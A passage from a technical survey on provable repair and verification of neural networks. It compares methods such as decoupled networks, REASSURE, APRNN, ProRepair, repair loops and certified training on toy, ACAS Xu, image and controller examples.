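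The linear program solver either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that satisfies all the conditions or proves that no change to that layer does. For example, suppose an engineer allows only b to change in the two-neuron network. At x = 1 the second neuron outputs 0, so P1 requires -1 + 0·b ≥ -0.98, which is false for every b. In larger problems, the proof may be a weighted sum of many inequalities, as in Farkas' lemma. A proof that no change works is more useful than a failed fine-tuning run, because the engineer then knows to try another layer.

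Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to make SqueezeNet correct on all 752 difficult images by repairing a single layer, and tested ten layers separately. Their program repaired seven of the layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that no repair exists for the other two. The repair that best preserved accuracy on other images took about eight and a half minutes.

The proof covers only repairs that change one layer of the value copy. An ordinary network can have a repair that the decoupled network lacks. For example, changing the constant inside the second neuron from 1 to 0.98 moves the bend in the ordinary network. In the decoupled network, that neuron stays off for inputs below 1, so changes to its value copy cannot affect the outputs for inputs between 0.98 and 1.

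If we make the change in the value copy anyway, the output falls to -1 as x approaches 1 and then jumps to -0.98. Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that decoupling makes the repaired network discontinuous. Two almost identical inputs can then get clearly different outputs, which is a drawback in a controller. The second copy also doubles the number of parameters.

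For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only part of property 8. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but the available programs could compute the linear pieces of such a network in at most two dimensions. The repair therefore used ten random two-dimensional slices of the region, each containing violations. Property 8 also allows either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program cannot encode. At each key point, the repair required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher, which is stricter than the property.

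The program repaired all ten slices in 21 seconds by changing the last layer, and proved that changing any other layer instead would not work. This is a large advance on repairing three points in a few days, because each slice contains infinitely many inputs. But a randomly chosen encounter in the region would almost never lie on one of the ten slices, so the guarantee covers hardly any of the situations an aircraft could meet.

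### Adding a patch

Fu and Li argue that the size of the weight change is a poor measure of how much a repair changes the network. Lowering a by 0.02 in the two-neuron network raises the output by 0.02x. The change is 0.02 at x = 1, where it is needed to satisfy P1, but 0.04 at x = 2, far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network whose output is close to zero everywhere except around the faulty region.

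The patch consists of a linear function and a support network. The linear function corrects the output within a single linear piece of the original network. For P1 on [0, 1], it can be p(x) = 0.02x, which turns -x into -0.98x. No correction can have a smaller maximum, since the output at x = 1 has to rise by 0.02. The support network controls where the correction applies. It outputs 1 on the faulty piece and falls to 0 outside it at a slope that the engineer chooses. With a slope of 10, it reaches 0 at x = 1.1. Beyond that point, the repaired network gives exactly the same output as the original, including on the whole range of P2.

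Both parts consist of ReLUs, so the repaired network stays continuous. Fu and Li prove that the method can always find a patch for a faulty input, and that with a steep enough slope the patch does not make a correct neighbouring linear piece incorrect. Pieces that do not touch the faulty one keep exactly the same outputs. Patching one faulty input also corrects the rest of its linear piece, which is a small region of inputs, and this works even for images with 784 pixels.

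The drawback is that every faulty piece needs its own patch. In a simplified collision avoidance network with three inputs, Fu and Li found 87 faulty pieces and repaired them all in about two and a half seconds. The patches added an average of 66 parameters each, or more than 5,700 in total, to a network that originally had about 3,000.

For large classifiers, engineers can attach the patch to a later layer instead of the input, as Fu and Li did with a version of AlexNet that has about 60 million parameters. This makes the patch smaller, but distant inputs are guaranteed to keep their outputs only if they are distant in the signals at that layer. Two pictures that look nothing alike may produce similar signals there, so repairing the output for one may change the output for the other.

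### Changing the early layers

APRNN, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the need for extra parameters. It changes the network so that the same neurons are active at every corner of a region, which makes the network linear across the region, and then applies linear programming. This keeps the network's original structure, but Ma and colleagues point out that requiring one activation pattern throughout a region rules out many possible repairs. The number of corners is still a problem. A region with 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners, and repairing it took APRNN more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

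Ma and colleagues' own program, ProRepair, avoids both difficulties by not using linear programming. It divides the network into an early part, which turns the input into internal signals called features, and a later part, which turns the features into the output. It then changes only the early part, so that faulty inputs produce features that the later part already handles correctly. A region repair goes through four steps:

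1. Bound propagation estimates where in the region the worst violation is. The program runs the network on that input and keeps it if it is a real counterexample.
2. For each counterexample, the program looks for a small box of features, close to the current ones, in which the later part provably gives an allowed output. It starts with a box around the current features and keeps moving the centre in the direction that improves the bounds.
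3. Gradient descent adjusts the early part to bring the counterexample's features towards the centre of the box, until the output is correct.
4. The program tries to prove the property on the whole region. If the proof fails, it halves the region along the input that matters most to the bounds, and repeats the steps on the pieces.

In the two-neuron network, the features are the outputs of the two neurons. At x = 1, the worst input for P1, they are (1, 0). If each box extends 0.01 in every direction, the box around (1, 0) contains features with an output as low as -1.02. Moving the centre to (0.99, 0.01) raises the lowest output to -1, and moving it to (0.98, 0.02) raises it to -0.98, which P1 allows. ProRepair would then adjust the weights inside the neurons to bring the features at x = 1 towards (0.98, 0.02). For example, the network -ReLU(0.98x) + ReLU(x - 0.98) reaches that point and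 satisfies P1 on all of [0, 1]. This repair moves a bend, which a decoupled repair cannot do.

The guarantee comes from step 4, not from gradient descent, which guarantees nothing here or in fine-tuning. The program returns a network only when it has a proof for every piece of the region, and it stops without returning one if there are more than 10,000 pieces.

### Results of ProRepair

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on the 36 ACAS Xu networks that the system uses after advising a turn. ProRepair repaired each one in 1 to 21 seconds, dividing the region into 22 to 445 pieces. APRNN repaired 8, even though people had divided the region for it by hand into more than 500 pieces. When ProRepair always cut the widest input range instead of the most influential one, it repaired 34 of the 36.

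This experiment uses a stricter version of φ2, the rule about distant, slow intruders. This version requires "clear of conflict" to have the best score, whereas φ2 only forbids it from having the worst. The stricter rule is a list of inequalities that must all hold, a form ProRepair accepts. Repaired networks that meet this rule also satisfy φ2, but they lose their apparently harmless bias towards repeating the previous advisory in these encounters. Ma and colleagues did not measure the repaired networks' accuracy because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public. The result is good evidence that ProRepair can repair a five-dimensional region, but it does not show that the aircraft would be safer.

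ProRepair is also much faster on lists of points. In 24 tests, Ma and colleagues gave each program 50 images containing the trigger for a backdoor. ProRepair corrected the network's output on all 50 every time, in under three seconds. The decoupled method ran out of memory in three tests and APRNN found no solution in two. In their remaining tests, both took minutes or hours.

Ma and colleagues compare ten methods, including these:

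| Method | Guarantees the property | Needs extra data | Keeps the network's structure | Repairs regions | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | no | yes | yes | no | medium |
| CARE | no | yes | yes | no | medium |
| NNrepair | no | yes | yes | no | low |
| REASSURE | yes | no | no | ReLU networks only | low |
| Decoupled networks | yes | no | no | piecewise linear networks only | low |
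| APRNN | yes | no | yes | networks with linear pieces only | low |
| ProRepair | yes | no | yes | yes | high |

ProRepair gets the best mark in every column of the table, but Ma and colleagues, who developed it, also chose the columns. Fu and Li, who developed REASSURE, published a similar table in which only REASSURE had every desirable feature. Ma and colleagues' table has no columns for two guarantees that ProRepair lacks. The linear programming methods can prove that no repair exists in the layer they change, whereas a repair may still exist when ProRepair fails to find one. REASSURE guarantees that distant inputs keep their outputs.

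Its other limits come mainly from the verifier it uses. On small colour images from CIFAR-10, it repaired all 50 test regions when 20 of the input values could vary, but only 41 when 160 could. With a cruder verifier, it repaired 49 of the 50 regions with 20 varying values and none of those with 160. It repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could vary, but each pixel could change by at most 0.001, a thirtieth of the limit in Boetius and colleagues' robustness property for similar images.

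Regions must also be boxes, with a separate range for each input. Ma and colleagues have not tested the method on unfair decisions, such as giving two people different answers because of their sex or race. They expect stronger verifiers to make the method more widely applicable, which seems likely given how much the choice of verifier mattered in their tests.

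## What a repair can miss or break

A provable repair guarantees the property the engineer asked for, but the repaired network can still fail on inputs the repair didn't cover, or start failing on inputs it used to handle correctly. Both problems occur in the two-neuron network.

### Two repairs of the two-neuron network

After the point repair at x = 0.99, which lowers a to about 0.9899, P1 still fails for every x above 0.99. The repair shrinks the faulty part of the interval from 2% to 1%, which makes the fault harder to find. Before the repair, 149 random tests gave a 95% chance of finding it. The same chance now requires 299 tests, the smallest n for which 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. An engineer who repeats the failed test and adds 50 random ones will see no failure about 60% of the time.

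This repair also breaks P2, which the original network satisfied everywhere. For x above 1, the output is now -0.9899x + (x - 1), which rises slowly and exceeds P2's limit of -0.98 between x = 1.98 and x = 2.

The region repair sets a to 0.98 and satisfies P1 on all of [0, 1]. Above 1, its output is 0.02x - 1, which is -0.97 at x = 1.5 and -0.96 at x = 2. P2 allows at most -0.98, so the repaired network now violates P2 by up to 0.02 on all of [1.5, 2], the whole range P2 covers. The original network violated P1 by at most 0.02, on a fiftieth of P1's range. The repair broke P2 even though no smaller change to a and b satisfies P1. Adding P2 as a second condition would have prevented this, but an engineer can only add properties that somebody has written down.

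Cohen and Strichman saw a similar effect in a toy classifier with eight neurons. When they solved for weights that satisfied a robustness property, the boundary between the two classes moved significantly. To counter this, they required the repaired network to agree with the original on every point in the data set.

### Three experiments from 2021

Researchers usually measure these side effects with two numbers. Drawdown is the accuracy a network loses on inputs the repair did not target. Generalisation is the accuracy it gains on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not in the repair set.

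Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their decoupled networks with ordinary fine-tuning and with a cautious variant. The variant changes one layer, penalises large changes and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set begins to fall.

The first experiment used SqueezeNet, cut down to nine labels. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 18.6% of the 752 difficult ones. After either provable repair or ordinary fine-tuning, it classified all 752 correctly. Accuracy on about 500 ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points after provable repair and by 13.4 or 15.4 after fine-tuning, depending on the settings. Cautious fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary images, but it left the network correct on only 18 to 19% of the difficult ones, about the same as before.

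The figure of 5.3 points is for the layer with the lowest drawdown, and repairing an early layer could cause a much larger drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose that layer using the same images on which they report the result, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

Still, a loss of 5.3 points nearly doubles the error rate on ordinary images, from 6.4% to 11.7%. Even if the repair fixed every difficult image the network will ever receive, it would increase the total number of errors unless difficult images made up more than about 6% of the inputs. There is no evidence on whether it fixes difficult images other than the 752, because those have no common feature that would define a set of similar ones.

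The second experiment could measure generalisation because fog is a feature that many images can share. The network had 88,010 parameters and classified handwritten digits. The repair set was 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy copy of it, and the repaired network had to label every image on each line correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested it on 10,000 other digits, in both foggy and clear versions.

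| Network | Correct on clear digits | Correct on unseen foggy digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 19.5% |
| Provable repair of layer 2 | 94.1% | 62.4% |
| Provable repair of layer 3 | 90.6% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 93.3% | 79.5% |

Repairing layer 3 more than tripled the accuracy on unseen foggy digits, although the network still got over a third of them wrong. Fine-tuning with the lower learning rate did better on both clear and foggy digits and took less than two seconds. However, a poorly chosen learning rate can ruin the network. In a run with 50 lines, the higher rate lowered accuracy by 85.2 points on clear digits and also reduced it on foggy ones. Fine-tuning also guarantees nothing about the points on each line that were not sampled. For an engineer who has good test data and wants high average accuracy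 in fog, fine-tuning with several learning rates and keeping the best result looks like the better choice here.

In the third experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ACAS Xu network N2,9 on ten two-dimensional slices of property 8. To test whether the repair carried over, they collected 5,466 counterexamples from 12 other slices. The repaired network handled 5,176 of them (94.7%) correctly. The repair generalised well, but the network still violates property 8 on the other 290.

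The repaired network also got all 5,466 tested points right that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning left fewer of the old counterexamples wrong (216) than the repair did, but it broke 650 of the points that used to be right. By the rule of three, 5,466 passes would support the claim that the repair breaks at most about one in 1,800 such points, but they are weak evidence about encounters outside property 8.

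### Drawdown in later methods

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on corrupted digits with four provable methods. Each method had to correct 100 corrupted images, and there were 15 kinds of corruption. The fog results on one network show how much the methods differ.

| Method | Correct on clear digits | Correct on other foggy digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 96.29% | 23.20% |
| Decoupled networks | 89.41% | 30.03% |
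| APRNN | 93.65% | 56.21% |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 23.20% |
| ProRepair | 94.54% | 81.93% |

All four methods met the requirement on all 100 images, so the guarantee alone would not help an engineer choose between them. REASSURE's local patches caused no loss of accuracy, but they also did not improve accuracy on other foggy digits. Ma and colleagues compare REASSURE to a look-up table. Across all the networks and corruptions, the average loss of accuracy was 1.76% for ProRepair, 8.97% for APRNN and 10.39% for decoupled networks.

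The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs came in the backdoor tests. A VGG11 network trained to classify traffic signs was right on 97.6% of ordinary signs, but an attacker's trigger could fool it. After repair with decoupled networks, it classified all 50 triggered images in the repair set correctly, but only 8.4% of ordinary signs. After repair with APRNN, it was right on 5.4% of ordinary signs. Both repairs were provably correct but left the classifier useless. ProRepair kept accuracy on ordinary signs at 96.7%.

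ProRepair's guarantee also covers only the 50 images. On one classifier with 100 labels, it fixed all 50, but the network still misclassified about 70% of other images containing the backdoor trigger. An engineer who relied on the guarantee would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Repairs without guarantees can also lower accuracy on other inputs. Usman and colleagues reported that the NNrepair repairs with the largest gains on poisoned and adversarial digits lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 3.11 and 3.14 points.

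### Regressions that accuracy hides

Drawdown is a difference between two averages, so it can hide new errors that are offset by corrections. If a repaired network classifies 30 of 1,000 test images correctly that it used to get wrong, but misclassifies 30 others that it used to get right, its accuracy stays the same and drawdown is zero. Software engineers call a new failure of this kind a regression.

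*NeuRecover* (2022) describes a "shuffling effect" in retraining, in which the network starts to classify many images correctly and many others incorrectly, even within one label. A company that has studied the network's failures and judged their risks then has to start again, even if the accuracy is as good as before. Arachne, the search program from 2019, repaired its target label well but caused many errors in another. *NeuRecover*'s own method corrected fewer images but also broke fewer.

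Arachne makes this trade explicitly. Sohn and colleagues score each candidate set of weights by

(N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1),

where N_patched counts the failing inputs that the candidate corrects, N_intact counts the correct inputs that stay correct, and L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the two groups. If both losses are equal and do not change, a candidate that corrects two more failures and breaks one more correct input gets a higher score. Sohn and colleagues argue that users may want this trade, for example to raise accuracy on a label that matters for safety at the expense of less important ones. That is reasonable if the user knows which labels will suffer.

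Forbidding regressions altogether leaves little room for repair. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), the number of corrected inputs drops to about 0 or 1 when engineers allow no regression on any training or test input. In some runs the weights hardly changed. Preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult, according to the paper, because a repair can only use known data, but protecting the known cases is still useful.

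### Repairing a controller without losing its proofs

When engineers repair a controller, the proofs they already have may be the most valuable thing to protect. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) tried to repair as many failures as possible without losing any proof. They worked with a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and a simulated car in a valley that must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other.

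Lu and colleagues divided the possible starting states into 2,000 regions for the underwater vehicle and 900 for the car. Their program, ISAR, works as follows:

1. A verifier tries to prove, for each region, that the vehicle completes its task from every starting state in it. ISAR protects the regions with a proof.
2. ISAR simulates 100 starting states from each region. A region with at least one failure needs repair.
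3. ISAR takes one failing region at a time and makes small random changes to the weights. It keeps changes that improve the results there, and sometimes a slightly worse one, to avoid getting stuck. It rejects any change that makes a sampled start in a protected region fail.
4. The verifier checks every region again.

ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for the car, and no protected region lost its proof. When Lu and colleagues removed the safeguards from the search, 9 regions lost their proofs for the underwater vehicle and 29 for the car.

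On the car, other methods lost far more proofs than ISAR did. STLGym, which retrains the controller by trial and error, repaired 23.9% of the failing regions at best, about the same as ISAR, but lost the proofs for 89.1% of the verified regions. Two methods that learn from examples of good driving lost 89.1% and 91.3%. Those two lost none on the easier underwater task, so a repair does not always destroy existing proofs.

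These losses may overstate the damage, because the verifier is sound but incomplete and a region without a proof may still be safe. But the engineer no longer has grounds to call that region safe, which matters for a safety-critical controller.

ISAR's safeguard is a form of testing, because it checks only sampled starting states during the search. The guarantee comes from the second verification in step 4. Lu and colleagues note that a protected region could fail this verification, although none did in their experiments.

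### What the certificate of a provable repair covers

A provable repair method already supplies a certificate, which is a good argument against requiring fresh verification. If the method is sound and its implementation has no bugs, verifying the repaired property again will find nothing new.

A repair's certificate covers only the property it proves. The region repair of the two-neuron network came with a valid proof of P1, but the repaired network violated P2 across P2's whole range. The proof for N2,9 covers only ten slices, and 290 known counterexamples lie outside them.

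The proof also applies only to the exact network that the method returns, which for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method is the decoupled network with its two copies. If an engineer puts the new weights into an ordinary network to save memory, the bends may move and the proof no longer applies. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave to future work the problem of converting the decoupled network back into an ordinary one that still satisfies the specification.

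Finally, the repair method's proof assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding. This matters more after a repair than before it, because the smallest possible repair always stops exactly at a limit; if it went further, a smaller change would have been enough. The repaired two-neuron network should output exactly -0.98 at x = 1, but a computer cannot store 0.98 exactly. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.98000002, so the stored network outputs -0.98000002 and violates P1. An error of 0.00000002 is harmless here, and the engineer can avoid it by requiring slightly more than the property does, such as an output of at least -0.979. A verifier that accounts for rounding would also find the violation.

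### Why earlier results expire

A certificate covers only one function, and a repaired network is a different function even if only one weight has changed. The original proof of P2 relied on the x terms of the two neurons cancelling, since -x + (x - 1) = -1. With a = 0.98, they no longer cancel, so the calculation fails at its first step.

For the same reason, a failure-rate bound obtained by testing the old network does not by itself apply to the repaired one. The engineer can reuse the test inputs and the oracle, so rerunning the tests takes little effort. But inputs that the engineer used in the repair cannot count towards the new bound. The repair made the network pass at 0.99, so passing there is no evidence about nearby inputs.

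An old certificate can still be used if the engineer shows that the repair changed the output by less than the old margin. P2 originally held with a margin of 0.02. The region repair raised the output by 0.02x, which is at least 0.03 on [1.5, 2] and so exceeds that margin. The REASSURE patch does not change the output on [1.5, 2], so the old proof of P2 still holds. This is a strong reason to use local patches in a network with many existing certificates, even though such patches generalise poorly.

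### Reusing part of an old proof

In other cases someone has to verify the network again, which can take far more computing time than the repair. For the underwater vehicle, Lu and colleagues' verifier took an average of 360 seconds per region, or about 200 hours of computing for all 2,000 regions, although it can process many regions in parallel. The repair took 26 minutes. For the car, a full verification takes about 494 hours, and the repair took six minutes.

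Much of a verifier's work goes into finding a useful way to split the problem into cases, and the same split often works for the repaired network. For example, the original proof of claim Q, that f(x) is at least -1.2 on [0.5, 1.5], splits the range at x = 1. After the region repair, the output is -0.98x on the left side and 0.02x - 1 on the right, and neither goes below -0.98. The verifier can therefore reuse the split and redo only the arithmetic.

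*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to branch-and-bound. Its verifier starts from the tree of cases it built for the old network, rather than from the whole problem as a single case, and chooses new splits based on which earlier ones helped. The method assumes that both networks have the same structure, so it does not directly cover repairs that add neurons, such as REASSURE's patches.

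*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier, based on logical constraint solving, that also reuses the old cases. If the old network satisfied the property, the verifier checks whether the old proof for each case still works with the new weights, and searches again only where it does not. If the old network had a counterexample, the verifier first searches the case that contained it. This suits a repaired network, because a fault may remain where the old one failed. If the verifier finds no counterexample there, it must still check the other cases, since the repair may have broken one of them.

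Both methods reuse the earlier search but still check the new network, so their answers are as reliable as those of a fresh verification. How much computation they save depends on the size of the change. When a modification substantially changes the network's behaviour, many old results no longer apply, and the program may have to search even more than before. A small repair to one layer can therefore take much less computation to verify than a retrained network, even if the two are equally accurate.

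## Joining analysis and change: repair loops, certified training and runtime correction

An engineer who verifies a repaired network may find a new counterexample and have to repair and verify the network again. Some programs automate this cycle. Other methods run a verifier's calculations during training, or correct the network's outputs during use without changing its weights.

### The repair loop

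Counterexample-guided repair alternates between a verifier and a program that changes the parameters:

1. The verifier looks for the input that violates the specification most.
2. If no input violates it, the loop ends with a proof for the current network.
3. Otherwise, the program adds the counterexample to a list.
4. The program looks for the parameters with the smallest J that give an allowed output for every input on the list. The verifier then starts again on the new network.

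Old counterexamples stay on the list, so a later change cannot undo an earlier correction. The verifier checks each property separately. The loop for P1 and P2 in the two-neuron network runs as follows.

| Round | a | b | Verifier's answer | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | P1 fails, worst at x = 1 | a ≤ 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 | P2 fails, worst at x = 2 | -2a + b ≤ -0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | P1 and P2 both hold | none |

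The region repair made after round 1 broke P2. The verifier detects this in round 2, and the next change must satisfy both conditions. The second condition keeps b at or below 2a - 0.98, so neither a nor b can exceed 0.98 in an acceptable setting. The final network outputs -0.98x on [0, 1] and -0.98 for x above 1.

Linear programming over all the corners of the two regions would have used conditions at 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. The loop needed only two of these, which helps when a region has tens of thousands of corners.

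The final network meets both limits exactly, so rounding could still break a property. Suppose the engineer asks for a margin of 0.001, so that P1 requires at least -0.979 and P2 at most -0.981. The loop then collects x = 1, x = 2 and x = 1.5 in turn, and ends with a = 0.979 and b = 0.975.

### Whether the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop ends, its result is a minimiser of the full repair problem, even though the program used only a finite list of inputs. If step 4 finds only a local minimiser, the result is also only a local minimiser.

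They also prove that the loop always ends for linear models with linear properties. On a bounded region with flat sides, a linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, and there are finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list, the model satisfies the property there, so the same corner cannot come up twice. A similar argument covers linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons if X is a box. The same reasoning explains why the loop had to end for P1 and P2. When only a and b change, the bends stay where they are, so the worst input is always 0, 1, 1.5 or 2.

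In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside X and can move whenever the parameters change, so counting corners no longer shows that the loop ends. If X is unbounded, the loop may run forever. Boetius and colleagues constructed a small ReLU network for which the counterexamples and the parameters both grow without limit. If X is bounded, the counterexamples cannot grow this way, but nobody has shown that the loop must end. The bounded case matters most because it includes the ACAS Xu properties and robustness around an image.

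Whether the repair loop always ends still appears to be an open question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its own loop ends, but assumes that the controller's policy has finitely many parts, that the repair selects from finitely many actions, and that the verifier checks only a limited number of steps ahead.

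The repair loop would also end for ordinary networks if each parameter could take only finitely many values, because each counterexample permanently rules out at least the current setting. This assumes that step 4 finds an acceptable setting whenever one exists. But an ACAS Xu network with 13,305 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^425,760 settings, so the argument gives no useful limit on the running time.

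*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) distinguishes repair with finitely many parameter values from repair with real-valued parameters. The first problem belongs to the class Σ₂. The paper places the second in a class for statements of the form "there are real numbers such that, for all real numbers, …". It notes that repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result, and argues that developers should state which problem their tool solves.

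### The worst counterexample or any counterexample

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which need not be the worst. In theory, this can keep the loop from ending. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.99 for P1, then 0.995, then 0.9975, halving the distance to 1 each time. The smallest repair for each counterexample is a = 0.98/x, which is always above 0.98, so P1 still fails between x and 1.

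Boetius and colleagues prove this with an even simpler model, θ - x, which must not be negative for any x in [0, 1]. The correct θ is 1. If the verifier returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, θ never rises above 1/2, so the loop does not get close to a solution.

They found no such trouble in their experiments. They adapted one verifier so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst, and used both versions to repair four kinds of network. Using the worst counterexamples often meant fewer repair rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping early was faster in most cases on the ACAS Xu networks and a handwritten-digit classifier. For smaller networks, the two versions rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

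A falsifier can speed up the loop further. Boetius and colleagues first used PGD to search for counterexamples and ran the verifier only when PGD found no more. PGD was about ten times faster than the verifier that stops early, and sometimes found larger violations. The verifier often found counterexamples that PGD had missed, so the loop ran for several more rounds.

Linear models do not need a repair loop, because the conditions at the corners are known in advance. Boetius and colleagues gave these conditions directly to a solver to repair linear models that look up entries in a database. With the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied the specification after repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing loops. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28% presumably had none.

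Practical loops also limit the number of rounds. CARE, the program by Sun and colleagues, stops after 100 rounds, or after 10 in a row without improvement, and may report that it could not repair the network. Besides a written property, a loop therefore needs a verifier fast enough to run many times and a way of changing the parameters that succeeds every time.

### Training against a bound

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds while the network is learning. It grew out of adversarial training, which aims to reduce the worst loss in a small box around each training image instead of the loss on the image itself:

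minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x'), y) over all x' within ε of x.

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training therefore runs PGD to find a bad x', and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. PGD may miss the worst point, so this loss, L_adv, can be too low. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to compute a loss, L_ver, that is never too low:

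L_adv ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ L_ver.

If training reduces L_ver far enough, no point in the box can have a high loss, but a stronger attack may still succeed if training reduces only L_adv.

The two-neuron network shows why certified training reduces accuracy. On [1.5, 2], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of -1.5a + b, which is -0.5 for the original weights. The original network satisfies P2, but a loss based on this bound would still penalize it for a violation of 0.48. The smallest weight change that makes both P1 and P2 provable with interval arithmetic sets a to 0.98 and b to 0.49.

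A single pass of interval arithmetic now proves both properties without splitting. But the output at x = 2 has fallen from -1 to -1.47, whereas the repair loop changed no output for x between 0 and 2 by more than 0.02. Training against a loose bound changes correct behaviour because the bound is too loose to prove that behaviour correct.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that networks with certified training generally do far worse on ordinary images than conventionally trained ones. Surprisingly, the best current methods still use plain intervals, although tighter bounds exist. They soften the effect of the loose bounds in several ways:

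- The original interval method begins with the ordinary loss and gradually gives more weight to L_ver, while ε grows to its final size.
- SABR uses PGD to find a bad point and computes bounds only for a smaller box around it. The resulting loss no longer covers the whole region.
- MTL-IBP mixes the two losses as α·L_ver + (1 - α)·L_adv.

The last two methods train on something weaker than a true upper bound, so a low training loss is not a proof. Researchers therefore run a complete verifier after training. They report clean accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which the verifier proves that the label is correct throughout the box.

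Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark and compared the best with earlier results, including those from the 2025 benchmark CTBench. The results for MTL-IBP depend heavily on the images and on ε.

| Images and ε | Clean, 2025 | Certified, 2025 | Clean, 2026 | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.74% | 93.90% | 98.66% | 93.73% |
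| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Certified training works very well on digits. On small colour photographs with ε = 8/255, the network mislabels almost half of the unperturbed images, and progress has stalled. With careful tuning, the original interval method reaches 35.35% certified accuracy on these photographs, slightly above the newer MTL-IBP.

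Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing the settings on the same test images they used to measure accuracy. When they chose the settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results were worse in nearly every case.

The verifier's speed also limits what researchers can report. Ladner and colleagues give results for two versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier, one wider than the other. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified the narrower network on 66.04% of images and the wider one on 60.28%, although the wider one has a higher clean accuracy, 85.37%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network, more than twice the share for the narrower one. If no allowed perturbation changes the label of any undecided image, the wider network is the more robust of the two, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

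Adversarial training can also produce a network that a verifier can handle. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that it led to 94% certification on CIFAR-10 at small perturbations, while interval training led to almost none. The adversarial result is plausible, since a verifier can certify any robust network and smaller boxes are easier to verify. The interval result conflicts with that of Kaulen and colleagues, whose tuned interval networks reach a certified accuracy of about 55% at 2/255. It may reflect poor settings more than a weakness of the method.

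### Networks built to satisfy a property

An engineer can also make a network correct by construction, by choosing a form that guarantees the property whatever weights training produces. One short proof then covers all of those weights. In the two-neuron network, training could adjust a new parameter c, with a = 0.98/(1 + c²). Then a is at most 0.98 for every value of c, and P1 holds. Similarly, a ReLU network whose weights between neurons are all zero or positive can never give a smaller output for a larger input.

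This works only when someone can turn the property into a restriction on the network's form. Zavatteri and colleagues note that several existing methods of this kind handle only special properties. Their own program accepts a much wider range of properties but relies on a verifier for its guarantee. It trains a network, looks for up to 50 counterexamples, and finds the closest allowed output for each. It then creates examples similar to the corrected ones, adds those that satisfy the property to the training data, and trains a new network from random weights. It repeats this process until the verifier finds no counterexample.

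They tested it on a household robot whose network has 28 inputs describing the room and 8 outputs that score how appropriate each action is. One rule requires mopping the floor to be the lowest-rated action when a child is within 0.6 metres. The program produced a certified network for each of the 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate, taking 16 to 65 rounds and 14 minutes to two and a half hours. The average squared error on test data rose only slightly, from 0.059–0.066 to 0.061–0.067. Some increase is expected because 1.5% of the human ratings in the data break the rule.

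Under another rule, mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal. Most networks satisfied this rule after fewer than a dozen rounds, but one took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.06 to 0.161. Guaranteeing that a network follows a rule can therefore take hours and increase its error, even when the network has 54 hidden neurons.

Zavatteri and colleagues use learning theory to argue that the loop ends with high probability, and leave a stronger guarantee for later work. The argument seems incomplete because such results usually show that enough examples make errors rare, but the verifier rejects a network that breaks the rule on even one input.

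### Correcting outputs while the network runs

Runtime correction leaves the trained weights unchanged and intervenes when a dangerous input arrives. For the two-neuron network, a gate could return -0.98 when 0.98 < x ≤ 1, and f(x) otherwise. Both properties then hold, and the outputs for P2 do not change. The drawback is a small jump at x = 1, where the output drops from -0.98 to -1.

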